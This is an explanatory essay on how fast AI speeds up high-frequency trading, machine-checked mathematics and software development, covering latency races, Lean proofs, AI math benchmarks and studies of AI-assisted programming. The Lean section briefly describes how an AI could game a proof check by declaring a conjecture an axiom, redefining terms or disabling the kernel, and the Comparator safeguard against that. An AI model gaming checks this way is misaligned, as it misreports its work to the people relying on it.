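The market maker usually loses the race. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) gives its chance of being sniped as (N − 1)/N when N equally fast firms take part. With six firms, it escapes only one time in six, even though no other firm is better informed.

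Traders rush to respond when the futures price moves. According to *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013), the rate of trading in SPY then rises about thirtyfold, starting when the news reaches the exchanges in New Jersey.

### Faster firms, the same prize

Firms have spent heavily to win these races. In 2010 Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a nearly straight cable between Chicago and New York. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete.

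Budish and colleagues found that as firms invested in speed, the typical price gap between the futures and SPY shrank in duration from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

To find out how common such races are, researchers need to see the losers' failed messages, which ordinary market data still leave out. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the Chicago exchange CME, finds transactions only microseconds apart but can't determine whether they were races, because the public feed doesn't include failed attempts.

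Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, had better data. They obtained every message that traders and the London Stock Exchange had sent each other about 350 large British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the failures. For the hundred largest companies, they found:

- about 537 races per share per day, or roughly one a minute;
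- a winning margin that was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second;
- 22% of all trading volume in races;
- an average prize of about £2.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They also accounted for 87% of the losses, so being among the fastest doesn't guarantee a win. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange let a firm win although its message had arrived slightly later than a rival's.

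A trading firm with a tiny lead can take all the profit because the exchange handles messages one by one, and the first order can use up the entire stale quote. The second firm then gets nothing, whether it is late by a microsecond or an hour. In most other work, whoever finishes second can still earn something. For example, a company that releases a good program a week after its competitor can still sell it.

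### Who pays for the race

Bostrom's rule is that a discovery is worth what people gain from having it earlier. In a trading race, the winner corrects a price perhaps ten microseconds before the next firm would have. That seems unlikely to benefit anyone outside the race, and the winner's profit comes from the market maker whose quote was stale.

Market makers pass the cost on by charging a wider spread. In Budish's model, firms keep joining the race until what they spend on speed equals what investors pay:

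λ · s/2 = N · c

Here λ is the number of investors who arrive to trade per unit of time, s is the spread (each investor pays half of it), N is the number of fast firms and c is what each firm spends on speed per unit of time. Investors end up paying for all the cables and microwave towers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every firm has to invest so that others don't trade against its outdated quotes, although they would all save money if none invested.

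The cost to any one investor is small. Aquilina and colleagues estimate it at 0.0042% of the value traded, or 42 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Extrapolating to share trading worldwide gives a total of about $5 billion a year. This assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015, so the total is much less certain than the count of races.

The waste is in the contest over the last few microseconds, not in automated trading as a whole. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* also cites evidence that automated trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative.

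### Batch auctions and circuit breakers

Budish and colleagues propose to end the race with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price.

This would help in two ways. First, most news would arrive early enough in each interval for slow and fast firms alike to react. A firm with a ten-microsecond lead would benefit only from news in the last ten microseconds, one ten-thousandth of the interval. Second, if several fast firms spotted a stale quote in that window, they would have to outbid each other for it, which would push the price towards the new value instead of giving the profit to whoever was first.

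Budish argues that a batch-auction exchange would attract traders, but that exchange owners have little reason to open one. American stock exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data. An exchange that switched would win business at first, but competitors could copy it, and then they would all lose that income. The few firms that profit from racing also have far more reason to defend the present system than ordinary investors have to oppose it. He thinks a push from regulators might be enough to get exchanges to switch.

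Circuit breakers address a different problem. They are automatic rules that halt trading when some measure, such as a fall in prices, passes a set limit, so that people have time to work out what is going on. They do nothing about sniping, which happens every minute in calm markets. Sandberg describes them as a fast form of governance for a small domain, but they work only if the designers chose the right thing to measure. A rule based on price and volume may miss a subtler change in how different securities move together, and people may feel safer than they are. (The wider gap between the speed of machines and the speed of human control comes up again with the safety of fast AI.)

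### Reflexes and deliberation

Firms in these races decide in advance what to do when the futures price jumps, so that they only have to react. Some build the rule directly into hardware to save time. A language model would be far too slow to compete. Even at 750 tokens per second, it needs about 1.3 milliseconds to write a single token, which is more than a hundred times the usual winning margin.

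People deliberate before the race, when they design the strategy and the equipment. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled people may be the most important thing firms spend money on to compete. A fast-thinking AI could help with that work, and a firm that found a better strategy a month before its rivals might profit for the whole month. But this would be an ordinary gain from faster research and have little to do with microseconds.

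Trading races also discourage thought. Budish notes that designers of trading programs have to give up some error-checking to gain speed. Sandberg recounts that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Checking what the tweet meant would have taken too long, and once prices were moving, even a trader who knew it was about a past war could lose money by acting on that knowledge.

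Some races fall between the two, such as the race to understand a long court ruling that affects a company's value. A person might need an hour to read it, while an AI could find the decisive paragraph in seconds. The first firm with such an AI could make a great deal of money. Once its competitors had one too, being faster than a human would no longer be an advantage, and the profit would go to whichever AI finished first, even by a moment.

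## Mathematics and machine-checked proof

Mathematics is closer to pure thinking than almost any other work. A proof can take months of thought, but it needs no laboratory, no customers and very little equipment. The main delay comes at the end, when somebody has to check the proof. Until recently, this was done by other mathematicians, who read at human speed. Computer programs can now do part of the checking, and AI systems have begun to write proofs that these programs can check.

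### From a problem to an accepted theorem

The work begins with choosing a problem, which is harder than it sounds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a paper about a test for AI mathematicians, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate results to aim for than to prove them. A faster AI can consider more candidates in a day, but it has no program to check which ones are worth pursuing.

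A mathematician then tries out ideas. Most of them fail, and the mathematician usually finds this out by working through the argument or doing a calculation, without waiting for anyone. Writing up an idea that works is also mostly thinking. An AI with a speed factor of 50 should need close to a fiftieth of a person's time for the work up to this point.

Checking and acceptance depend on other people. A journal sends the manuscript to referees, who have their own research to do. Major results typically need months or years of expert review before mathematicians accept them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians often post their papers online long before the referees finish, so colleagues can build on a result at their own risk.

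### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. This checking takes no insight because logicians have an exact definition of a proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) credits David Hilbert with a version in which a proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, if the list already contains "6 is even" and "if 6 is even, then 36 is even", the next line can be "36 is even".

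The AI companies mostly use Lean, which began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. Its logic is richer than Hilbert's, but checking is just as mechanical:

1. Someone writes the theorem, and any definitions it needs, in Lean's language.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof, using results from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that others have already put into Lean.
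3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the axioms and rules, and rejects the proof if it finds a gap.

Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

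An AI under pressure to produce a proof might also cheat. It could declare the conjecture an axiom, make it trivially true by redefining one of its terms, or switch off the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom prevent this with a program called Comparator, which compares the theorem and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A user then has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the sealed-off environment it runs in.

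Computers can check even enormous proofs quickly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, said it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the result. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) puts the length at roughly 250,000 pages, which would take someone reading twenty pages a day about 34 years to read.

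### What Lean cannot check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended claim. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls this the crucial part that people still have to verify. For example, Lean's subtraction for non-negative whole numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a carelessly written conjecture can be false for that reason alone.

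Sometimes the original question is vague. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI system that worked on a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about the "density" of certain sets of numbers. "Density" has several technical meanings. The system disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and the conjecture remains open under a third. Even if each formal proof is correct, someone still has to decide which meaning Erdős intended.

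Lean also does not check whether a theorem is new or interesting. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so checking that it has the intended meaning takes far less work than refereeing the whole argument.

### Refereeing at fifty times human speed

Suppose a proof takes a person 200 days of thought and then 180 days of refereeing, for a total of 380 days. An AI that thinks 50 times faster (k = 50) needs only 4 days of thought, but refereeing still takes 180 days, so the total is 184 days. This is only about twice as fast as the person, and an infinitely fast AI would save just four more days.

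If a proof assistant replaces the referees, the person needs 200 days and the AI about 4. The waiting share w falls from 47% to almost nothing, which restores the full fiftyfold speedup.

This leaves out the work of putting the proof into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes formalisation as essentially a separate project, and sometimes an enormous one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, most of them for one deep theorem that the ordinary proof could cite but that Mathlib didn't yet contain.

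AI can do much of this work too. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise it, which added about a fifth to the time. At that rate, the 4 days in the example would become nearly 5, and a day of checking on the scale of the Riemann proof would bring the total to 6. That is still about thirty times faster than the 184-day route.

The remaining waits come during the work, when an agent repeatedly runs Lean to check unfinished pieces of a proof. Like a programmer's one-minute tests, each run takes the same time however fast the agent thinks.

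### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements of AI proofs rarely mention the failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to correct this with FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark released in September 2026 that fixes the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, looking for those that seemed hardest and most interesting and whose solutions would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The AI works alone with an offline library of papers and must prove or disprove each problem in Lean. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

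Of five models, only GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours. It also disproved a third during the same run, but Epoch had metered Astra at another model's prices and later found that this solution had really cost $405, so it didn't count. Across all of Epoch's attempts, including many with larger budgets, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Hours per solution | Cost per solution |
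|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | 27 and 84 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | 20 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | 41 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and continuing the doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets with a smaller largest number, about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough.

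These times don't yield a speed factor, because nobody had solved the problems before and work on them was not continuous over the 95 years since 1931. They do suggest that the unsuccessful models failed for reasons other than speed. Astra's failed attempts in the official run ended when the money ran out, well before slowness could have been the limit. A fast mode would have reached the same failures sooner, and at a higher price per token, $300 would have bought less reasoning. The other models had the same limits and solved nothing, so Astra's advantage was presumably the quality of its mathematics.

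More thinking helped a little. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed. But Epoch also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, and none succeeded. As with chess engines, extra time did little to close a large gap in ability. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

The list has since shrunk quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 problems as solved as of 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month.

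### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the speed can grow this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

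OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a timetable of the company's work on the problem. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. A group of nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that result, and passed useful ideas between groups. On 5 September a group of about 10,000 agents had the proof.

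The Navier–Stokes effort took only four days mostly because many copies of the model worked in parallel. Published figures put its output at about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens per second, slightly slower than GPT-6 Astra's standard service. One agent would need a century to produce as much text at that rate, and five and a half years even at the 750 tokens per second of OpenAI's fastest mode for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 10,000 agents surely repeated each other's work, so a single one might have needed far fewer tokens. The quality of the model also mattered, since OpenAI calls it significantly more capable than Astra.

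It also had a good starting point, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the strategy that the proof relies on, which combines a sequence of smooth flows into one that breaks down. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining task was to make the outside force smooth too.

The closest comparison in calendar time is with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, whose work had set off the rumour. Buckmaster said their progress had been slow for most of a year. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof for the frictionless equations with an outside force, while OpenAI's 100 agents spent 50 hours on the version without an outside force. Comparing a year with two days doesn't measure k, because the problems were different and both sides used AI. Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies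 that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Most mathematicians now believe the result. In September Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the Lean code compiles and that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a complication that emerged on 6 October: a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. So the theorem is probably correct, but Lean hasn't verified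 the written proof that people are trying to read.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent.

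If that is true, these papers are much closer than the Navier–Stokes proof to the work of a single fast mind. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat the one-agent claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. (Three hours of computing power may not be three hours on the clock either, if the system follows several lines of thought at once.)

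The release included 16 problems that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin had worked on for years, according to the Czech outlet e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. The model took hours, and he reportedly wept. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the model found answers that he had not. An AI that only matched his ability but ran fifty times faster would have done fifty years of his work in one year. That might have solved some of the 16, but nobody knows how many.

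Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others one day after publication. At that time, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and the rest needed human readers to check them. OpenAI planned to add more Lean versions. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about how to publish the papers has not endorsed their contents.

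Adamczewski and Bloom report that a project called First Proof needed 30 experts to review 39 AI-written solutions, with two or three on each. At the same ratio, OpenAI's manuscripts would occupy about 550 referees. First Proof's referees probably had an easier time than OpenAI's would, because its problems had short proofs and mathematicians had already solved them.

Not all of OpenAI's later releases have been open to checking. On 26 October the company claimed a proof related to another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that underlies particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct, so mathematicians outside the committee can't referee it, however fast they work.

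### Proofs that few people understand

Many mathematicians object that a correct proof isn't enough. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that the point of the Navier–Stokes problem had been "the human understanding behind it", and that this understanding was very hard to get from OpenAI's paper. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't separate the important steps from the routine ones. Maynard was among 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

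Buckmaster is just as critical of AI writing on his own side. He called the first proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read" and apologised that one of the papers they rushed out after OpenAI learned of their work was "AI slop".

The time people take to understand a proof counts as waiting here. If the goal is for people to learn why a theorem is true, the job ends only when they have learned it, so w is large however quickly the AI and Lean finish. For example, while trying to understand Astra's matrix argument for problem 1, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski regard their informal accounts of the proofs as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

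The objection is strong against the papers as they stand, but weaker against what fast AI could do. Bad exposition is partly a failure to think about the reader, and a fast AI has plenty of time to think. At k = 50, it could spend a subjective month finding a simpler proof or writing a better introduction and still deliver the paper within a day. Human readers would then need less time, though their reading would still limit the pace of the work.

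An AI that only wants to use a theorem doesn't have to wait for people to read the proof. Once the theorem is in Lean, other AI systems can cite it in their next proof, and a chain of results could grow far beyond what any person has read. The techno-science.net article *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* (2026) reports that something like this happened on a small scale with the Riemann proof. Alpöge helped plan the strategy and guide the search, but Claude's arguments gradually went beyond what he could have produced himself.

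### What a lead in mathematics is worth

Most theorems have no immediate use. Quanta Magazine sees no direct practical consequences from the Navier–Stokes proof, because the equations ignore the molecules that make up real fluids. Even results about computation can be useless in practice. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, lists OpenAI's November claim to have found exactly how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians say that the proof is not yet fully verified and that its methods are too impractical to use.

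Some mathematics becomes valuable, but usually after other people have done a lot more work. CNA's example is compressed sensing, a technique from the mid-2000s for reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements than before. It greatly shortened MRI scans that could take half an hour or more. A fast AI might have found the theory sooner, but engineers would still have had to build it into scanners. The author, a mathematician for 45 years, also doubts that current AI would have asked the right question.

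A mathematical lead is hard to keep, too. Rivals can use a published theorem, and even an unpublished one can leak enough to be useful. With only a rumour to go on, OpenAI got from other people's progress to a Millennium problem in four days. By Bostrom's rule for valuing discoveries, a four-day lead on a theorem with no application is worth little apart from publicity. OpenAI's advisory group has asked AI companies not to turn their results into marketing exercises. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), fears that such races will lead researchers to stop sharing promising ideas, which would slow everyone who relies on them.

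Cryptography is the main exception. Encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, so whoever finds a shortcut may be able to read other people's messages. The finder can use it without peer review, manufacturing or anyone's permission, and has a strong reason to keep it secret. The shortcut is also easy to check by seeing whether the decrypted messages are readable.

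In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses for about $100,000 in tokens, according to Willison. Headlines on AIAIAI.FYI include a report that Anthropic has since found theoretical flaws in methods meant to resist future quantum computers, and a rumour that American intelligence has warned technology firms about an unpublished discovery. None of this is a public break of widely used encryption. A theoretical flaw may only slightly reduce the number of steps an attack needs, leaving the attack infeasible.

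If someone did find a practical way to break the encryption, how long their lead lasted would depend as much on defenders as on rival mathematicians. Defenders would first have to learn that the break existed, then replace the encryption in browsers, banks and old machines that nobody has updated for years. A fast AI might find the break in a week, and its owner could keep benefiting until the replacement was finished.

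## Writing and releasing software

Programming happens entirely on computers, and a machine can check much of the result within minutes. But people still decide what a program should do, colleagues read the changes, and customers have to install the new version. A fast AI saves a lot of time on some of these steps and none on others.

### From a request to a working feature

Suppose a bank wants to let customers freeze a lost card from its phone app. Someone first has to write a specification, which describes what the program should do. A fast AI can think of awkward cases in seconds, such as whether a frozen card should still pay for monthly subscriptions. But only the bank can decide how to handle them, and its card department may take days to reply.

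Writing the code is nearly all thinking. A compiler then translates it into instructions the machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Automated tests run the new version and compare what it does with what the programmers expected. A careful programmer may need fewer rounds of compiling and testing, but the machine's speed determines how long each round takes.

The programmer then submits the change as a pull request, a request for colleagues to merge it into the shared code. A colleague reads it for mistakes, usually after finishing other work. The bank releases the new version to a few customers first and waits for complaints. After that, the feature is useful only once a customer has installed the update and loses a card.

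The table uses made-up hours for a change that takes a human team two working weeks.

| Step | Thinking (hours) | Waiting (hours) | Total at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 8 | 12 | 12.2 |
| Coding | 28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Compiling and testing | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Review | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Release | 0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Whole change | 36 | 44 | 44.7 |

Coding time falls from three and a half days to about half an hour, but the software change as a whole is finished only 1.8 times faster. If an AI also did the review almost instantly, the change would be finished 3.2 times faster.

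### Bun's eleven-day port

A port, which moves an existing program to another programming language, avoids most of these waits. The largest well-documented example is the port of Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes.

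*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner was testing his own employer's model.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop. Typically, one copy of Claude wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. About 64 copies were running at the peak. Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching their output and correcting the loops.

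Writing the code took the least time, and testing took more than half of the calendar time. After three hours of planning with Claude and a trial on three files, Sumner started translating all 1,448. According to his log, the copies of Claude wrote about 758,000 new lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May, none of which worked yet. Two days later, they were working through some 16,000 compiler errors. From 8 May until the merge on 14 May, they ran the tests on six combinations of operating system and processor and fixed whatever failed.

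Part of that time was spent waiting. Some tests take more than a minute, and others write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner had also forgotten to raise the machine's limit on disk operations, so one slow search could freeze it for minutes. The copies also interfered with each other. Two minutes into the main run, one copy set aside unfinished changes in the folder they all shared and another restored them, so Sumner had to ban the commands they had used.

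Claude wrote 690 million tokens. Spread over eleven days and 64 copies, that is about 11 tokens per second each, roughly a fifth of a leading model's usual speed. The copies that were running must have written faster than this, because 64 was the peak, but they also spent time reading and waiting. A single copy writing nonstop would have needed 160 days to produce as much text at 50 tokens per second, or just under eleven days at 750.

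### What the port would have taken by hand

Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. It cost around $165,000 in tokens and, by his estimate, was about 33 times faster in calendar time. Nobody has tested the estimate, and he says the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing bugs.

Users didn't get the new code as soon as it was merged. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Willison found signs of it in his own copy. The first stable public release came on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge, according to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). The work took 109 days up to that release, a bit less than a third of Sumner's year. This comparison understates the time saved, because the release included many unrelated features and a human port would also have needed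 a trial period.

By July, Sumner had fixed all 19 known regressions, or things that the port had broken. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" check, but Rust removes "debug_assert!" checks from released versions, along with any code inside them. In one case, this removal broke the automatic refreshing of web pages under development.

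The new version also fixed 128 old bugs. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested it on a known memory leak. The test program passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds with the old version, but stayed below about 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds with the new one. Two weeks after the stable release, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) listed fixes for 202 more issues, but that total doesn't show how many came from the port.

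### Why a new product takes longer

The Rust version of Bun was meant to do what the Zig version already did, so Sumner didn't have to ask customers what they wanted. Bun also had about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they run on both versions. Sumner could merge the code himself. The remaining work was mostly thinking and machine time, which makes a port like this close to thought-bound.

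A new product has no old version to copy. Somebody can write tests for it only after deciding what it should do, and often nobody knows that until people have tried it. If half of a six-month project is spent waiting for trial users, even a very fast AI needs at least three months. The AI could build ten versions at once and show each to different users, which might reduce the number of trial rounds, but each round would still take as long as the users need.

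### Timing experienced programmers

METR tested whether AI saves programmers time on ordinary tasks. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Domenic, who took part with a project that imitates much of a web browser, calls the result surprising.

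This result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In the raw results (METR, 2026), the 10 developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. In its progress report for February 2026, METR says recent models bring "material acceleration" but this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably.

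Working time also became hard to record, because developers did other tasks while an agent ran. A programmer who supervises three agents may spend less time on each change even if it takes longer to finish. Both trials timed people working with AI, so even perfect data would not give the speed factor of an AI working alone.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

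AI did not necessarily cause all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers argue that these methods underestimate the gain when the benefit grows over time. That is plausible, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

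The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But AI code can be wordy, so more lines don't necessarily mean more work done. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and the data don't show whether the fixes were for old bugs or ones that AI had just introduced.

The company was also an unusually good place for AI to help. It put no limit on spending, and its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The gain was about 44% in repositories started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects.

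### The reviewers fall behind

The company's total output of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The company coped mainly by having people review less:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
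| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human review didn't speed up. Among changes that got written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to merge in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others between the first human review and the merge, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change.

Quality didn't obviously drop when people read less of the code. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because lenient reviewers merge more. The share of changes undone is better evidence, but it only covers faults that somebody noticed fairly soon.

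People skip review outside this company too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests made by a person with AI close without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests written with AI. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

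AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found that the rounds were longer but no more numerous.

### From lines of code to users

A merged pull request may still be a long way from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones who hadn't, and compared the two groups before and after adoption.

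AI autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents, to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary.

The gain shrinks even more when measured from lines of code through to releases. IT Brew gives the paper's figures for agents that write code alongside the developer: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

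Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links, slow inputs that limit total output however abundant the others become. Here the weak link is human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic formula, output Y depends on AI effort A and human effort H as follows:

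Y = (a·A^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here a is the weight on AI effort and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If both efforts have equal weight (a guess, for illustration) and AI effort grows 2.8 times while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

With σ = 0.5, H fixed at 1 and A equal to k, this becomes Amdahl's law, the earlier speedup formula, with 1 − a as the waiting share. The estimated σ of 0.25 therefore implies a smaller gain than the 47% that Amdahl's law would give in the same example. But the estimate describes how people worked with AI when the researchers collected their data. A company that hands review to AI, as the one in the previous example largely did, changes which tasks need people.

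The comparison has other weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have adopted an agent because they were about to start an ambitious project. Releases can also come months after the code is written. Total usage is an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may just replace a worse one. App marketplaces also don't include companies' internal software.

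### Should important software be slow to build?

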